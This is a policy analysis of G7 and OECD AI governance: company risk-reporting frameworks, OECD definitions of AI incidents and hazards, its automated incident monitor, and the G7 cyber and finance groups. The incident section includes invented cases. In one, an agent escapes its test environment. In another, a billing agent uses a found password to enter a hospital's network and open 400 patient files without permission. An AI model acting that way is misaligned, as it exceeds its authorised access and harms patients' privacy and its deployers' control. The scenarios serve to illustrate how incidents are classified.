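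The answers also varied in quality by type of company. Telecommunications operators and IT services firms wrote methodically about security protocols, legal review and oversight by managers, but said little about the risks of frontier models. Large enterprise technology companies gave detailed accounts of safety teams and automated testing. Some small firms mixed useful content with advertising.

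Bogen and colleagues blamed the OECD's questions for part of the vagueness. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", so companies could answer without explaining what they did, especially on questions about who was responsible for a risk and how the organisation reduced it. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make practices easier to count, but will not necessarily lead companies to explain them better.

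The most specific results so far under version 2.0 concern agents. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post from December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Their activities range from a few internal research agents to agent features across thousands of product releases. Of these 26 organisations:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's life;
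- 8 assess the whole system rather than the model alone.

The last figure is the most worrying for security. A whole-system assessment covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the setting in which it works. Assessing only a model that seems harmless in a chat window would miss the serious damage it could do if somebody gave it a company's passwords and access to its servers.

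One firm with fewer than ten employees checks each AI tool for the connections it can reach and "what it could do without human action", so size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Most large developers could presumably do the same.

These figures may not reflect what organisations do, because an organisation may follow a practice without reporting it, or report one it follows badly. The organisations also all volunteered, and those that take risk management seriously were probably more likely to do so. Among all companies that use agents, the proportion that assess the whole system could easily be lower than 8 in 26.

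### Two developers' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025, using the same version 1 questions. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Anthropic's report of the same title (2025) took very different approaches.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use incident reports, including those from other organisations? | Yes | Yes |
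| How can outsiders report a problem? | Through a disclosure policy, a feedback form for unexpected model behaviour and a programme that pays people who find bugs | Refers to "Post-Deployment Monitoring" on its Transparency Hub, a set of public web pages |
| How does it secure its tests? | Restricts access, keeps audit logs and monitors the environment for certain tests, such as those of unreleased models | Refers to "Security During External Testing" on the hub |
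| How does it protect its systems? | Has outside experts simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments, and monitors its advanced agents | Refers to "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" on the hub |
| How does it share information about threats? | Passes on lessons from real attacks, such as targeted phishing, to other AI developers | Has signed an information-sharing agreement as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |

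OpenAI's answers are much more useful to somebody who reads only the OECD's website, but they still leave out a lot. OpenAI wrote that its test environments met "high security standards" and followed its own internal standards, but a reader cannot tell whether an outside expert would consider them adequate.

Anthropic answered most questions on security and incidents by referring to its own site. When the OECD asked how it protected model weights, managed vulnerabilities and detected insider threats, Anthropic answered with one sentence that named two sections of the hub. The hub may well contain the relevant details. Under "Post-Deployment Monitoring", for instance, Anthropic describes how it updates its usage policy and the filters that detect misuse, and how outsiders can report security problems.

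Anthropic's use of links is defensible because a company can update its own site whenever its practices change, whereas an answer on the OECD's site may be a year old. But if Anthropic changes or deletes the linked pages, nobody can use the OECD report to establish what it claimed in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the first-round reports relied heavily on links, and that large firms with a lot of public documentation were the most likely to use them. They suggested that companies copy the relevant text into the form and briefly explain any link.

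In the answers compared here, neither company describes a particular incident with its date, cause and consequences. The OECD had not asked them to.

### The case for the framework and the objections to it

Supporters can argue that version 2.0 makes companies easier to compare, which was one of the framework's original aims. A government can quickly see which developers claim to isolate their tests or log what their agents do, instead of searching through dozens of policies and technical documents that each company has organised in its own way. An official could then ask a developer why it left a box empty when its main competitors had all ticked it.

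According to Bogen and colleagues, reporting can also help an organisation clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Companies can learn from one another's reports, and a small firm might copy a larger one's method for controlling agents. Business customers can use the reports to choose a supplier and decide what to put in the contract. These benefits depend on people reading the reports, but about half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail.

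American companies' participation is probably the framework's greatest political achievement. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have now reported twice to an international organisation, though no law required it. The G7 has not obtained comparable reports from them on test results or incidents.

The objections are still serious. Reporting is voluntary, and fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped the OECD develop the framework had reported by the time of Bogen and colleagues' study. A company with poor security has an obvious reason not to report. As more small firms join, the OECD's totals will also be less informative about frontier developers unless it analyses those developers separately.

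The lack of verification matters most where a false answer would be dangerous. Readers can often check whether a company publishes its safety policy, but not whether it could detect an employee copying its model weights. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies indicate which parts of their reports an independent auditor has examined, and give the auditor's name, the date of the audit and its findings. This would be a sensible next step because readers could give more weight to audited claims, and the OECD would not have to inspect anybody.

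Annual reporting is harder to justify for security than for other subjects. A description of how a board oversees risk may stay accurate for years, but a developer can release several models and change what its agents are allowed to do within a few months. More frequent reports would help only a little, because they would still describe procedures.

On balance, the framework is worth keeping as a public record of what companies claim to do. It can improve governments' situational awareness if officials read individual reports closely and ask questions about them. It contributes almost nothing to incident response, though governments may learn in advance which companies have a channel for sharing incident reports and who may use it.

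### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The simplest way to prevent self-selection would be to make reporting compulsory. Brookings has argued that any AI standards the G7 agrees with companies should be enforceable. In the same way, each G7 country could require the frontier developers on its territory to complete the questionnaire every year and penalise false answers. Meta and xAI would then have to report along with their competitors. These rules would need national or EU legislation.

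Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that it serves a different purpose from regulation. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, summarised in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, participants discussed how voluntary frameworks can complement national policies. They argued that such frameworks speed up learning, support innovation and help countries converge on what matters most for safety and rights.

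The point about speed has some force, because the OECD replaced version 1 with a substantially different form in less than 16 months and added questions on agents as companies began to use them widely. Legislators would struggle to keep up. A compulsory form might also make companies less open, because their lawyers would want to remove anything that could later count as a false statement. The burden would fall hardest on small firms, which the OECD has been trying to attract.

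But a voluntary framework can complement national policy only where such a policy exists. If a country has no law requiring developers to disclose their security practices, a developer that declines to report to the OECD may face no consequence. Concern for small firms is a weak argument against compulsory reporting if the duty applies only to the few companies developing frontier models. The best arrangement is probably compulsory reporting for those companies and voluntary reporting for everyone else.

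A law that only made the present questionnaire compulsory would bring in developers that do not yet take part, but their answers would still be about procedures, and a government would still need the power and staff to check them. Legislators would do better to require independent audits of the answers on model security and testing, and to create a separate duty to report incidents promptly.

Governments could put pressure on companies without waiting for a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest counting a meaningful report in a company's favour when governments buy AI systems or award funding. This would work best on developers that want government contracts. It would also give officials a reason to read the reports and decide what counts as a good answer, a decision the OECD has so far avoided. Companies may resist having their answers judged. Researchers who had interviewed 11 of the participants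 met with objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

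## How the OECD defines, records and counts AI incidents

The OECD handles individual incidents separately from its questionnaire on company practices. In January 2023 it formally set up an expert group to develop a common way of reporting AI incidents and a monitor to track them. Two of the group's four co-chairs worked for the US government, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and one at the White House, so American officials helped shape the definitions from the start.

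### Incidents, hazards and the lines between them

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and separated actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

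- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Perset and Aranda also defined more severe versions of both terms.

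| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident | An agent leaves its test environment, and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers |
| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | Testers find that a widely used agent can switch off a power station |
| AI incident | Leads to actual harm | A criminal uses a chatbot to write software that steals a small firm's savings |
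| Serious AI incident | Leads to a death, to serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An AI-assisted attack closes an emergency department and a patient dies |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources | An AI-assisted attack leaves a region without electricity for weeks |

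Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident.

Misuse fits these definitions because "use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* gives the example of a woman who paid fraudsters €830,000 after they sent her deepfake videos of Brad Pitt. Harmful actions that an AI agent takes without authorisation also fit the definitions, as a use or a malfunction of the system.

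Attacks on AI systems fit the OECD's definition of an incident less well. If a spy steals a model's weights, the developer suffers a loss, but the AI system did not cause it. The theft is arguably a hazard, because the thief could use the model to do harm. A government that wants to count model thefts would be wise to say so in its own rules.

Near misses are also hard to classify. Perset and Aranda treat them as hazards, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat them as incidents. They use "hazard" for a flaw or condition that exists before anything happens. Suppose one agent nearly breaks into a bank, while another could break into one only if somebody connected it to the internet. The OECD would call both cases hazards, although the near break-in is a much more urgent warning.

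The threshold for a serious incident also leaves room for disagreement. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a week-long hospital shutdown might not qualify unless a patient was seriously harmed. Perset and Aranda modelled their wording on the EU's AI Act, but the two texts differ on rights. In the version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights is enough for a serious incident. The OECD's wording requires the breach itself to be serious, so a privacy breach could be a serious incident under the Act but an ordinary one in the OECD's statistics.

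Perset and Aranda call these working definitions and let each country decide which events to cover. This probably made agreement easier, but two countries using the OECD's terms could still produce totals that aren't comparable.

### The common incident framework

The following year, the OECD based a reporting form on these definitions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its news monitor, its portal on product recalls and the AI Incident Database, an independent collection of human-reviewed entries. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others they considered essential. The 29 criteria fall into eight groups, and only seven of the criteria are compulsory.

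| Group | Number of criteria | What the reporter describes | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's role, the person reporting, supporting material, date, country, name of the system, developer or deployer | Title, description, the system's role, the person reporting, supporting material |
| Harm | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, any wrongful or unintended use | Severity, type of harm |
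| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights, relevant OECD AI Principles | None |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, how widely the system is in use | None |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data | None |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between several AI systems | None |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and its level of autonomy | None |
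| Other | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | None |

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. Someone could therefore submit a complete report of a break-in without stating when or where it happened, or which agent was responsible. This helps people who know only some of the details, but a government that received hundreds of such reports could not use them to find out whether one model was causing most of the incidents.

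Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria compulsory in their own forms. A national cyber agency should probably start with these four and let people answer "unknown".

Anyone who knows about an incident can submit the form, including government officials, members of public interest groups, the developer's employees, users and victims. Reporters must give personal details such as their role, affiliation and email address. Officials would need these details to ask follow-up questions, but employees who fear being sacked might not report if they have to identify themselves.

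A country can adopt the framework without changing its law because the OECD standardised only the description of an incident. National law still determines who has to report, to whom and by when. Perset and colleagues intend the framework to complement existing national systems without overriding laws on privacy, intellectual property or security. An agency could add the seven compulsory criteria to a form it already uses and match its own categories of harm to the OECD's, but it might still need legal authority to send completed reports abroad.

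It is harder to establish which countries have adopted the framework. The Global Partnership on AI approved the paper in December 2024, but this does not oblige its members to use the form. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it but name none that had adopted it, and an agency could use the criteria without announcing it. The clearest user is the OECD itself, which labels entries in its news monitor partly with criteria from the framework.

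### An invented case: an agent in a hospital's files

This case is invented. A Canadian billing company tells an AI agent to settle its unpaid invoices. The agent finds a Portuguese hospital's password in an old email, logs in without permission and opens 400 confidential patient files. The hospital notices the login two days later. It finds no sign in its records that the agent copied the files or sent them to anyone.

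The event is probably an AI incident even though nothing leaked. Patients have a right to privacy, and in the EU unauthorised access to personal data can itself breach the law. If the agent had opened only the hospital's cleaning contracts, the event would be better described as a hazard. Even then, it would be an incident if the hospital had shut down its computers to investigate and postponed operations, because the agent would have indirectly disrupted critical infrastructure.

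The event is probably not a serious incident, although a country with strict rules on medical records could classify it as one. Someone who assumed that harm requires a leak might, in good faith, report it as a hazard.

The hospital's security officer might fill in the main criteria like this:

| Criterion | Entry | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI agent opens patient files at a Portuguese hospital | Yes |
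| Description | An agent logged in with a stolen or leaked password and opened 400 files; no sign of copying | Yes |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause | Yes |
| Person reporting | Security officer at the affected hospital, with email address | Yes |
| Supporting material | Extract from the access log | Yes |
| Severity | Incident | Yes |
| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights | Yes |
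| Date and country | 3 March; Portugal | No |
| AI system and its developer or deployer | Unknown | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Healthcare and public health | No |
| Autonomy | High: no human in the loop | No |
| Action taken | Blank, because this is mainly for the developer or deployer | No |

An official in another country could learn from this form that an agent had entered a hospital's network and read private data without a person approving each step. The official could then look for similar cases in other countries. If the billing company also filled in a form, it could name the agent and describe the steps the company took to stop it.

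An emergency responder would still need to know:

- whether the agent, or another copy of it, still has access;
- which account it used and which internet addresses it connected from;
- whether it changed anything, such as creating a new account for itself;
- whether it has tried to enter other hospitals;
- whether text from the files remains in the agent's memory or on the servers of the company that runs the model;
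- whom to telephone at the billing company and the developer, including at night.

Text left in the agent's memory would be easy to overlook. The agent processed the files when it read them, so copies may exist on the model provider's servers even if the hospital's own records seem to show no problem.

The security officer could put some of these details in the description or attach them as supporting material. But the form has no specific fields for them, so another hospital might include different information, and software could not easily match the two reports.

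The OECD does not deserve much criticism for this, because Perset and colleagues did not design the framework for emergencies. They point out that it gives no specific guidance on what to do after an incident. The form is most useful once the hospital has contained the break-in and somebody has established the facts.

### How the OECD monitor works

Most of the OECD's information about incidents currently comes from the press. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public website that software updates every day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process has worked as follows since November 2024:

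1. **Collecting the news.** Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. **Selecting AI news.** The OECD's software retrieves events with tags such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 of these a day.
3. **Classifying the events.** A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
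4. **Checking the articles.** The same two models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If the software first labels an event as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
5. **Describing the event.** Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, and the software favours outlets that rank highly in their own country.
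6. **Removing duplicates.** The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event.
7. **Publishing.** The software adds the entry to the website, with an AI-generated explanation of its label.

The software processes events that are between one and four days old. It adds new articles to an entry for four days, after which it is likely to treat further coverage as a separate event. This works well for a car crash, which journalists report at once, but less well for a break-in, where details may emerge over months. If the victim announces the break-in in July, the developer explains it in August and outside investigators publish their findings later still, the monitor could contain three entries for the same event.

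The OECD's method does not include human review of each entry, and the OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information. The live site of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,000 entries in November 2026. The first 17 entries dated 12 November consisted of nine incidents and eight hazards. A security official could learn something from two of the incidents: the arrest in Spain of a man who had allegedly used AI tools to hack into a city's traffic system and extort money, and a North Korean scheme that used deepfake video calls to steal over $400 million in cryptocurrency.

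The eight hazards were much less useful. They included entries on a new Israeli cruise missile, a German drone software company that had raised $30 million, and a Federal Reserve governor's warning about jobs. Two more, almost identical, were about people suspected of using smart glasses to cheat in South Korean exams. None described an AI system that somebody had stopped just before it caused harm.

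Better software could merge the exam entries, but the missile entry is partly due to how the OECD defines a hazard. An AI-guided missile could plausibly injure someone, so it meets the definition even if nothing has gone wrong. The incidents have a similar problem. One of the nine was a new lawsuit against several AI companies, which the software counted as an incident because the plaintiffs cited earlier cyber attacks. If the monitor already had entries for those attacks, it counted them twice.

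### What the monitor's trends measure

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including cyber attacks, privacy, child safety and synthetic media. It identifies which themes took up an increasing, intermittent or declining share of the coverage. The OECD says on the monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

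*From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a trade-press article, puts the growth of the OECD's monitor in 2025 at about 330 reports a month and the AI Incident Database's total at 1,140 incidents. At that rate, the monitor added as many entries about every three and a half months as the database had collected since it began. Much of this difference must come from how the two projects search for incidents and what they accept.

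It is less clear that the share of AI news has fallen. In a January 2026 talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the monitor's developers described the share as stable, though they may have used a different period. The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024. It has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method, but until it finishes, the change could account for part of any difference between earlier and later years.

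Even a perfectly consistent method would leave a bigger problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. Roughly:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harmful events reported

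The following invented example shows how these can move in different directions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out by AI agents | 1 million | 2 million |
| Harmful events per million tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Total harmful events | 100 | 100 |
| Share that journalists report | 10% | 30% |
| Incidents in the monitor | 10 | 30 |
| All AI news events | 200 | 1,000 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 5% | 3% |

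The monitor's count triples, although the number of harmful events stays the same and the danger per task halves. If the danger had stayed at 100 harmful events per million tasks, there would have been 200 such events in Year 2. If journalists had reported 15% of them, the monitor's count would still have been 30. An official who saw only the count could not tell whether agents had become safer or the harm had doubled.

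The same problem affects longer periods. Suppose a monthly count grew by a factor of 3.5 over several years. If people used AI twice as much and journalists became 75% more likely to report each harmful event, that would explain the whole rise. An increase in harm per use could also explain it, and readers could not tell from the count alone which explanation was right.

Dividing by all AI news does not solve the problem either. In the example, the incident share falls because coverage of AI products, investments and elections grows faster than coverage of incidents, so the fall is not evidence that AI has become safer.

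The OECD is usually careful about this distinction. It accurately calls the website an "automated media discourse monitor". But its overview page, *AI Incidents*, claims that existing data show "an exponential increase in AI incidents", and warns in the same sentence that media and academic reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents. The data can support at most a claim about reported incidents.

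Mengesha and colleagues suggest borrowing from epidemiology. An analyst would first ask a narrow question, such as how many conversations of a certain type led to harm in a given year, and then make separate estimates of harm and use. If harm grew faster than use, the problem would be escalating. If the evidence was too weak to estimate either one, the analyst would not answer the question.

They tried this on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. But the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, apparently because a few of them summarised problems affecting many users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. For AI security, an analyst could compare break-ins by agents with the number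 of agents that have access to outside networks, if developers were willing to disclose that number.

### What news reports leave out

The monitor is still useful for following public trends. It is free and covers many countries, and officials can search it by industry or type of harm. Someone investigating a deepfake fraud in one country might find an earlier case elsewhere that shows how the criminals worked. Ministers can also use the 14 themes to see which dangers their voters are reading about. But officials should treat an entry as a lead to investigate, because the OECD has not confirmed that the story is true.

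The OECD's records omit incidents that nobody discloses. The OECD started with press reports because many other incidents never become public, and it has never claimed that its coverage is complete. The missing incidents are unlikely to be a random sample, because a company that discovers an embarrassing break-in before any journalist does has a reason to keep quiet. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases drawn from the media over-represent incidents involving large, English-speaking organisations. In its data, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. This could reflect how many people use OpenAI's products, how closely journalists watch the company or how dangerous its systems are, but the count does not separate these explanations.

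*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues more broadly, in discussing the AI Incident Database, that accumulated incident data usually reflect people's reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. Closer human review would improve individual entries but not reveal events that stayed secret.

Near misses are even less likely to reach the press. If an engineer stops an agent one step before it enters a company's network, no victim complains and journalists often have nothing to see. Yet the engineer learns almost as much about the danger as they would from a real break-in. Wei and Heim studied how nine safety-critical industries in the United States collect this sort of information, and found that eight had reporting systems other than independent databases. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, technicians and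 air traffic controllers.

Wei and Heim warn that people will stop using a voluntary reporting system meant for learning if it also leads to fines. They suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies accountable. In the United States, companies can already confidentially report attacks on AI, such as tampering with a model, through a site that the non-profit MITRE launched in April 2025.

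The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly to the monitor, using the common framework. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Direct submissions would help the monitor capture events that journalists overlook, but developers are unlikely to admit near misses on a public website. The OECD would learn more from developers if it let them report in confidence and published only a summary after the danger had passed.

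The third major gap is in information about technical causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad types and look for trends. To find out why an agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, an investigator would need to see its instructions, the tools it could use and a record of what it did. The developer and the company using the agent hold most of this. A newspaper article might report that the agent "went rogue", but the hospital needs to know whether the agent ignored an instruction, misunderstood one or followed one correctly.

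### Managing risks that nobody can estimate

Governments usually assess a danger by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do. Incident counts with these gaps cannot provide a reliable probability, especially for harmful actions by agents, which have a short history. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), published in December, addresses this difficulty. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé wrote it as guest authors, and according to its disclaimer, their opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

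They distinguish risk, where officials can estimate both likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where officials cannot reliably estimate one or both. For example, officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow. If officials wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late to prevent harm.

Régis and her co-authors present a guide produced with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Its main advice is to spend less effort on predicting events and more on making society resilient, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. For the invented hospital, this could mean cancelling old passwords, keeping patient files separate from billing systems and practising how to treat patients when the computers are down. These precautions would help against both AI agents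 and human intruders.

The advice is sensible, and resilience reduces the need for accurate predictions, but governments cannot protect everything at once. To decide whether to spend money first on protecting hospitals, banks or power stations, they still need some idea of which attacks are most likely.

Incident reports can still help with these decisions even if the totals are unreliable. A detailed account of how an agent entered a hospital's systems could reveal a weakness that hundreds of other hospitals share, and they could fix it without knowing the probability of an attack. So governments would gain more from a few thorough reports, shared quickly with operators of similar systems, than from a more precise monthly count.

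## The G7's cyber and finance groups

G7 officials already discuss cyber security in three groups, one each for national cyber agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. 春夏冬 reports that the October 2026 chair's statement lists all three as existing channels, alongside a working group of digital officials. The French presidency has suggested linking them at a higher level, but for now they remain separate.

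| Group | Started | Members | Main work | Known work on AI | Publicly known crisis arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Working Group | 2024 | Heads of national cyber agencies | Threat analyses, good practice, common guidelines | Guidance on listing an AI system's components | None |
| Cyber Expert Group | 2015 | Finance ministries, central banks, supervisors | Cyber security of the financial sector | 2025 statement on AI | A communication protocol and regular exercises |
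| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | 2016 | Foreign ministries | International law and norms for cyberspace | None | None |

### The national cyber agencies

Italy's presidency created the Cybersecurity Working Group, which first met in Rome in May 2024, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, chairs the group this year. Its members run the national cyber agencies or hold similar posts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (2025) calls the group a "community of practice".

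These agencies are the most likely recipients of an urgent warning, and sharing threat analyses is one of the group's stated purposes. But the group works through meetings, with a plenary in Paris on 27 May 2026 and a second planned for the autumn. Neither ANSSI's account nor the Paris declaration mentions an emergency telephone line, a duty officer or a rule for when one member should alert the others. The agencies probably call each other directly in a crisis and may not need the G7 for that.

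AI was one of four priorities in Paris, alongside telecommunications, small firms and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In its declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recognised that attackers use large language models and that AI systems are themselves "high-value targets" for people who want to corrupt them or steal data. It gave the conventional advice to build secure software, use international standards and fix the most critical flaws first. This is sensible, since an attacker with an AI model still needs a way into a system. However, the declaration does not cover AI agents that break into systems without anyone telling them to.

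In June 2026, the Canadian, British and American agencies issued a blunter warning with their counterparts in Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They warned that frontier models could fundamentally change cyber capabilities within months, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. The French, German, Italian and Japanese agencies did not sign the warning.

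### An ingredient list for AI systems

The working group's most concrete product on AI is its guidance on the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the parts that make up a piece of software. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) set out how to extend SBOMs to AI. Experts led by Germany and Italy then worked on the details from August 2025 to February 2026, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the resulting minimum elements for an AI SBOM in May.

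The elements fall into seven clusters. One describes the inventory itself, including who wrote it and when. The others cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The entry for a model should include its version, its producer, its known weaknesses, the earlier model it came from and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

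Suppose researchers discover that somebody has tampered with a model that hundreds of companies downloaded. A company with a good inventory could search for the model's name, compare the hash and know within minutes whether it was running the corrupted version. Without one, it might have to ask each supplier and wait for them to check.

The inventory could also help investigators after a break-in by an agent. It should describe how data moves through the system, which outside services the system uses and how agents communicate with each other. Investigators could use this to see where the agent might have gone next. They would still need the agent's logs to find out what it did, because the inventory lists parts and connections rather than events.

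The guidance is voluntary and creates no new standard or legal requirement. It works best for models that a company runs on its own computers, because a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the model's weights and has to trust the provider's entry.

Cyber agencies from all seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the list jointly. The United States was therefore willing to agree to a detailed technical text on AI security in 2026. The group took about 11 months to get from the concept to the list, which is reasonable for guidance but far too slow for addressing a particular threat.

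### The diplomats

The G7 leaders decided to create the Ise-Shima Cyber Group at their 2016 summit in Japan. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group (ISCG)*), the group first met that October and discussed international law, norms of behaviour, building confidence between states and helping other countries improve their defences. Its output consists of diplomatic texts, such as a chair's report reaffirming the members' vision of an open and secure cyberspace (G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group, 2018).

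There is no public sign that the group has worked on AI or that it exchanges information during an attack. Its most plausible role would come after an AI-assisted attack, if investigators concluded that a foreign state had directed it and the G7 governments wanted to respond together. The group could also discuss the harder question of what one state owes another when a company's AI agent breaks into a computer in another country without any government's involvement.

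### The financial authorities

The Cyber Expert Group, which dates from 2015, is the oldest of the three and has the clearest role in an emergency. According to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025), its work includes co-ordinating the G7's response to a cyber incident in finance. US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* (September 2025) describes it as a platform for information sharing, co-operation and incident response. Its members include the EU's financial authorities as well as those of the seven countries. The US Treasury and the Bank of England chaired it in September 2025, when Canada held the G7 presidency, so its chairs need not come from the country holding the presidency.

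The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025. It covers how AI can help defenders, for example by spotting fraud and unusual network activity, and how it can help attackers write more convincing phishing messages and search for weaknesses faster. It also covers attacks on AI systems, including poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the instructions a model follows.

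The most distinctive part concerns dependence on a few suppliers. If many banks use the same AI provider, one serious incident there could affect all of them at once. The harm would depend on what the banks use the AI for and how easily they could replace it. A bank might have to stop making payments if it lost its fraud checks, whereas losing its chatbot for a day would only annoy customers.

The group suggested questions for financial firms to ask themselves, including whether their incident plans account for AI-enhanced attacks and "AI-specific incidents". It advised authorities to build their own expertise and talk to technology firms, but it set no guidance or regulatory expectations. The group noted that more autonomous systems bring new risks and that badly governed models may behave unpredictably, but it did not describe an AI agent attacking someone on its own initiative.

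The same month, the group published a more practical text on how to handle a serious incident together. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) recommends that authorities and firms agree in advance on:

- what sort of incident activates the joint response, and who can escalate it;
- whom to contact in each organisation;
- which platform they will use to exchange information, and what they will use if it fails;
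- how they will protect confidential information;
- who will speak to the public.

Separate guidance from the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) covers reconnecting a firm to the rest of the financial system after a serious incident. This would be particularly difficult after an intrusion by an AI agent, because other banks would want to know that no copy of the agent was still running. Both texts are advice for people designing their own arrangements, and neither describes how the G7's own crisis protocol works.

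### Seven years of cross-border exercises

The group tests its arrangements by rehearsing invented attacks.

| Date | Scenario | Known participants |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Malware infects a technical component that much of the financial sector uses | 24 financial authorities, over three days |
| 2021 | A significant cross-border incident | Finance ministers and central bank chiefs |
| April 2024 | A large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure in every G7 country | 23 financial authorities and private companies |
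| May 2026 | A large attack across every G7 country | Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities |

The 2019 exercise was the first cross-border exercise at G7 level, according to Insurance Journal's *G7 Countries Will Simulate Major Cross-Border Cyber Attack on Financial Sector* (2019). A month before the exercise, Bank of France governor Villeroy de Galhau (2019), in *Cybersecurity*, stressed the importance of the communication protocol the authorities had designed. He also wanted to turn the lessons into written principles, repeat the exercise regularly and eventually include other countries.

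The G7 published a guide to cyber exercises in 2020. Ministers and central bank chiefs took part in an exercise the following year, as BloombergQuint's *G-7 Runs Cyber-Security Exercise as Financial Threats Climb* reported. Private companies joined the next one, according to the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024). After the May 2026 exercise, the US Treasury (2026) announced a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often.

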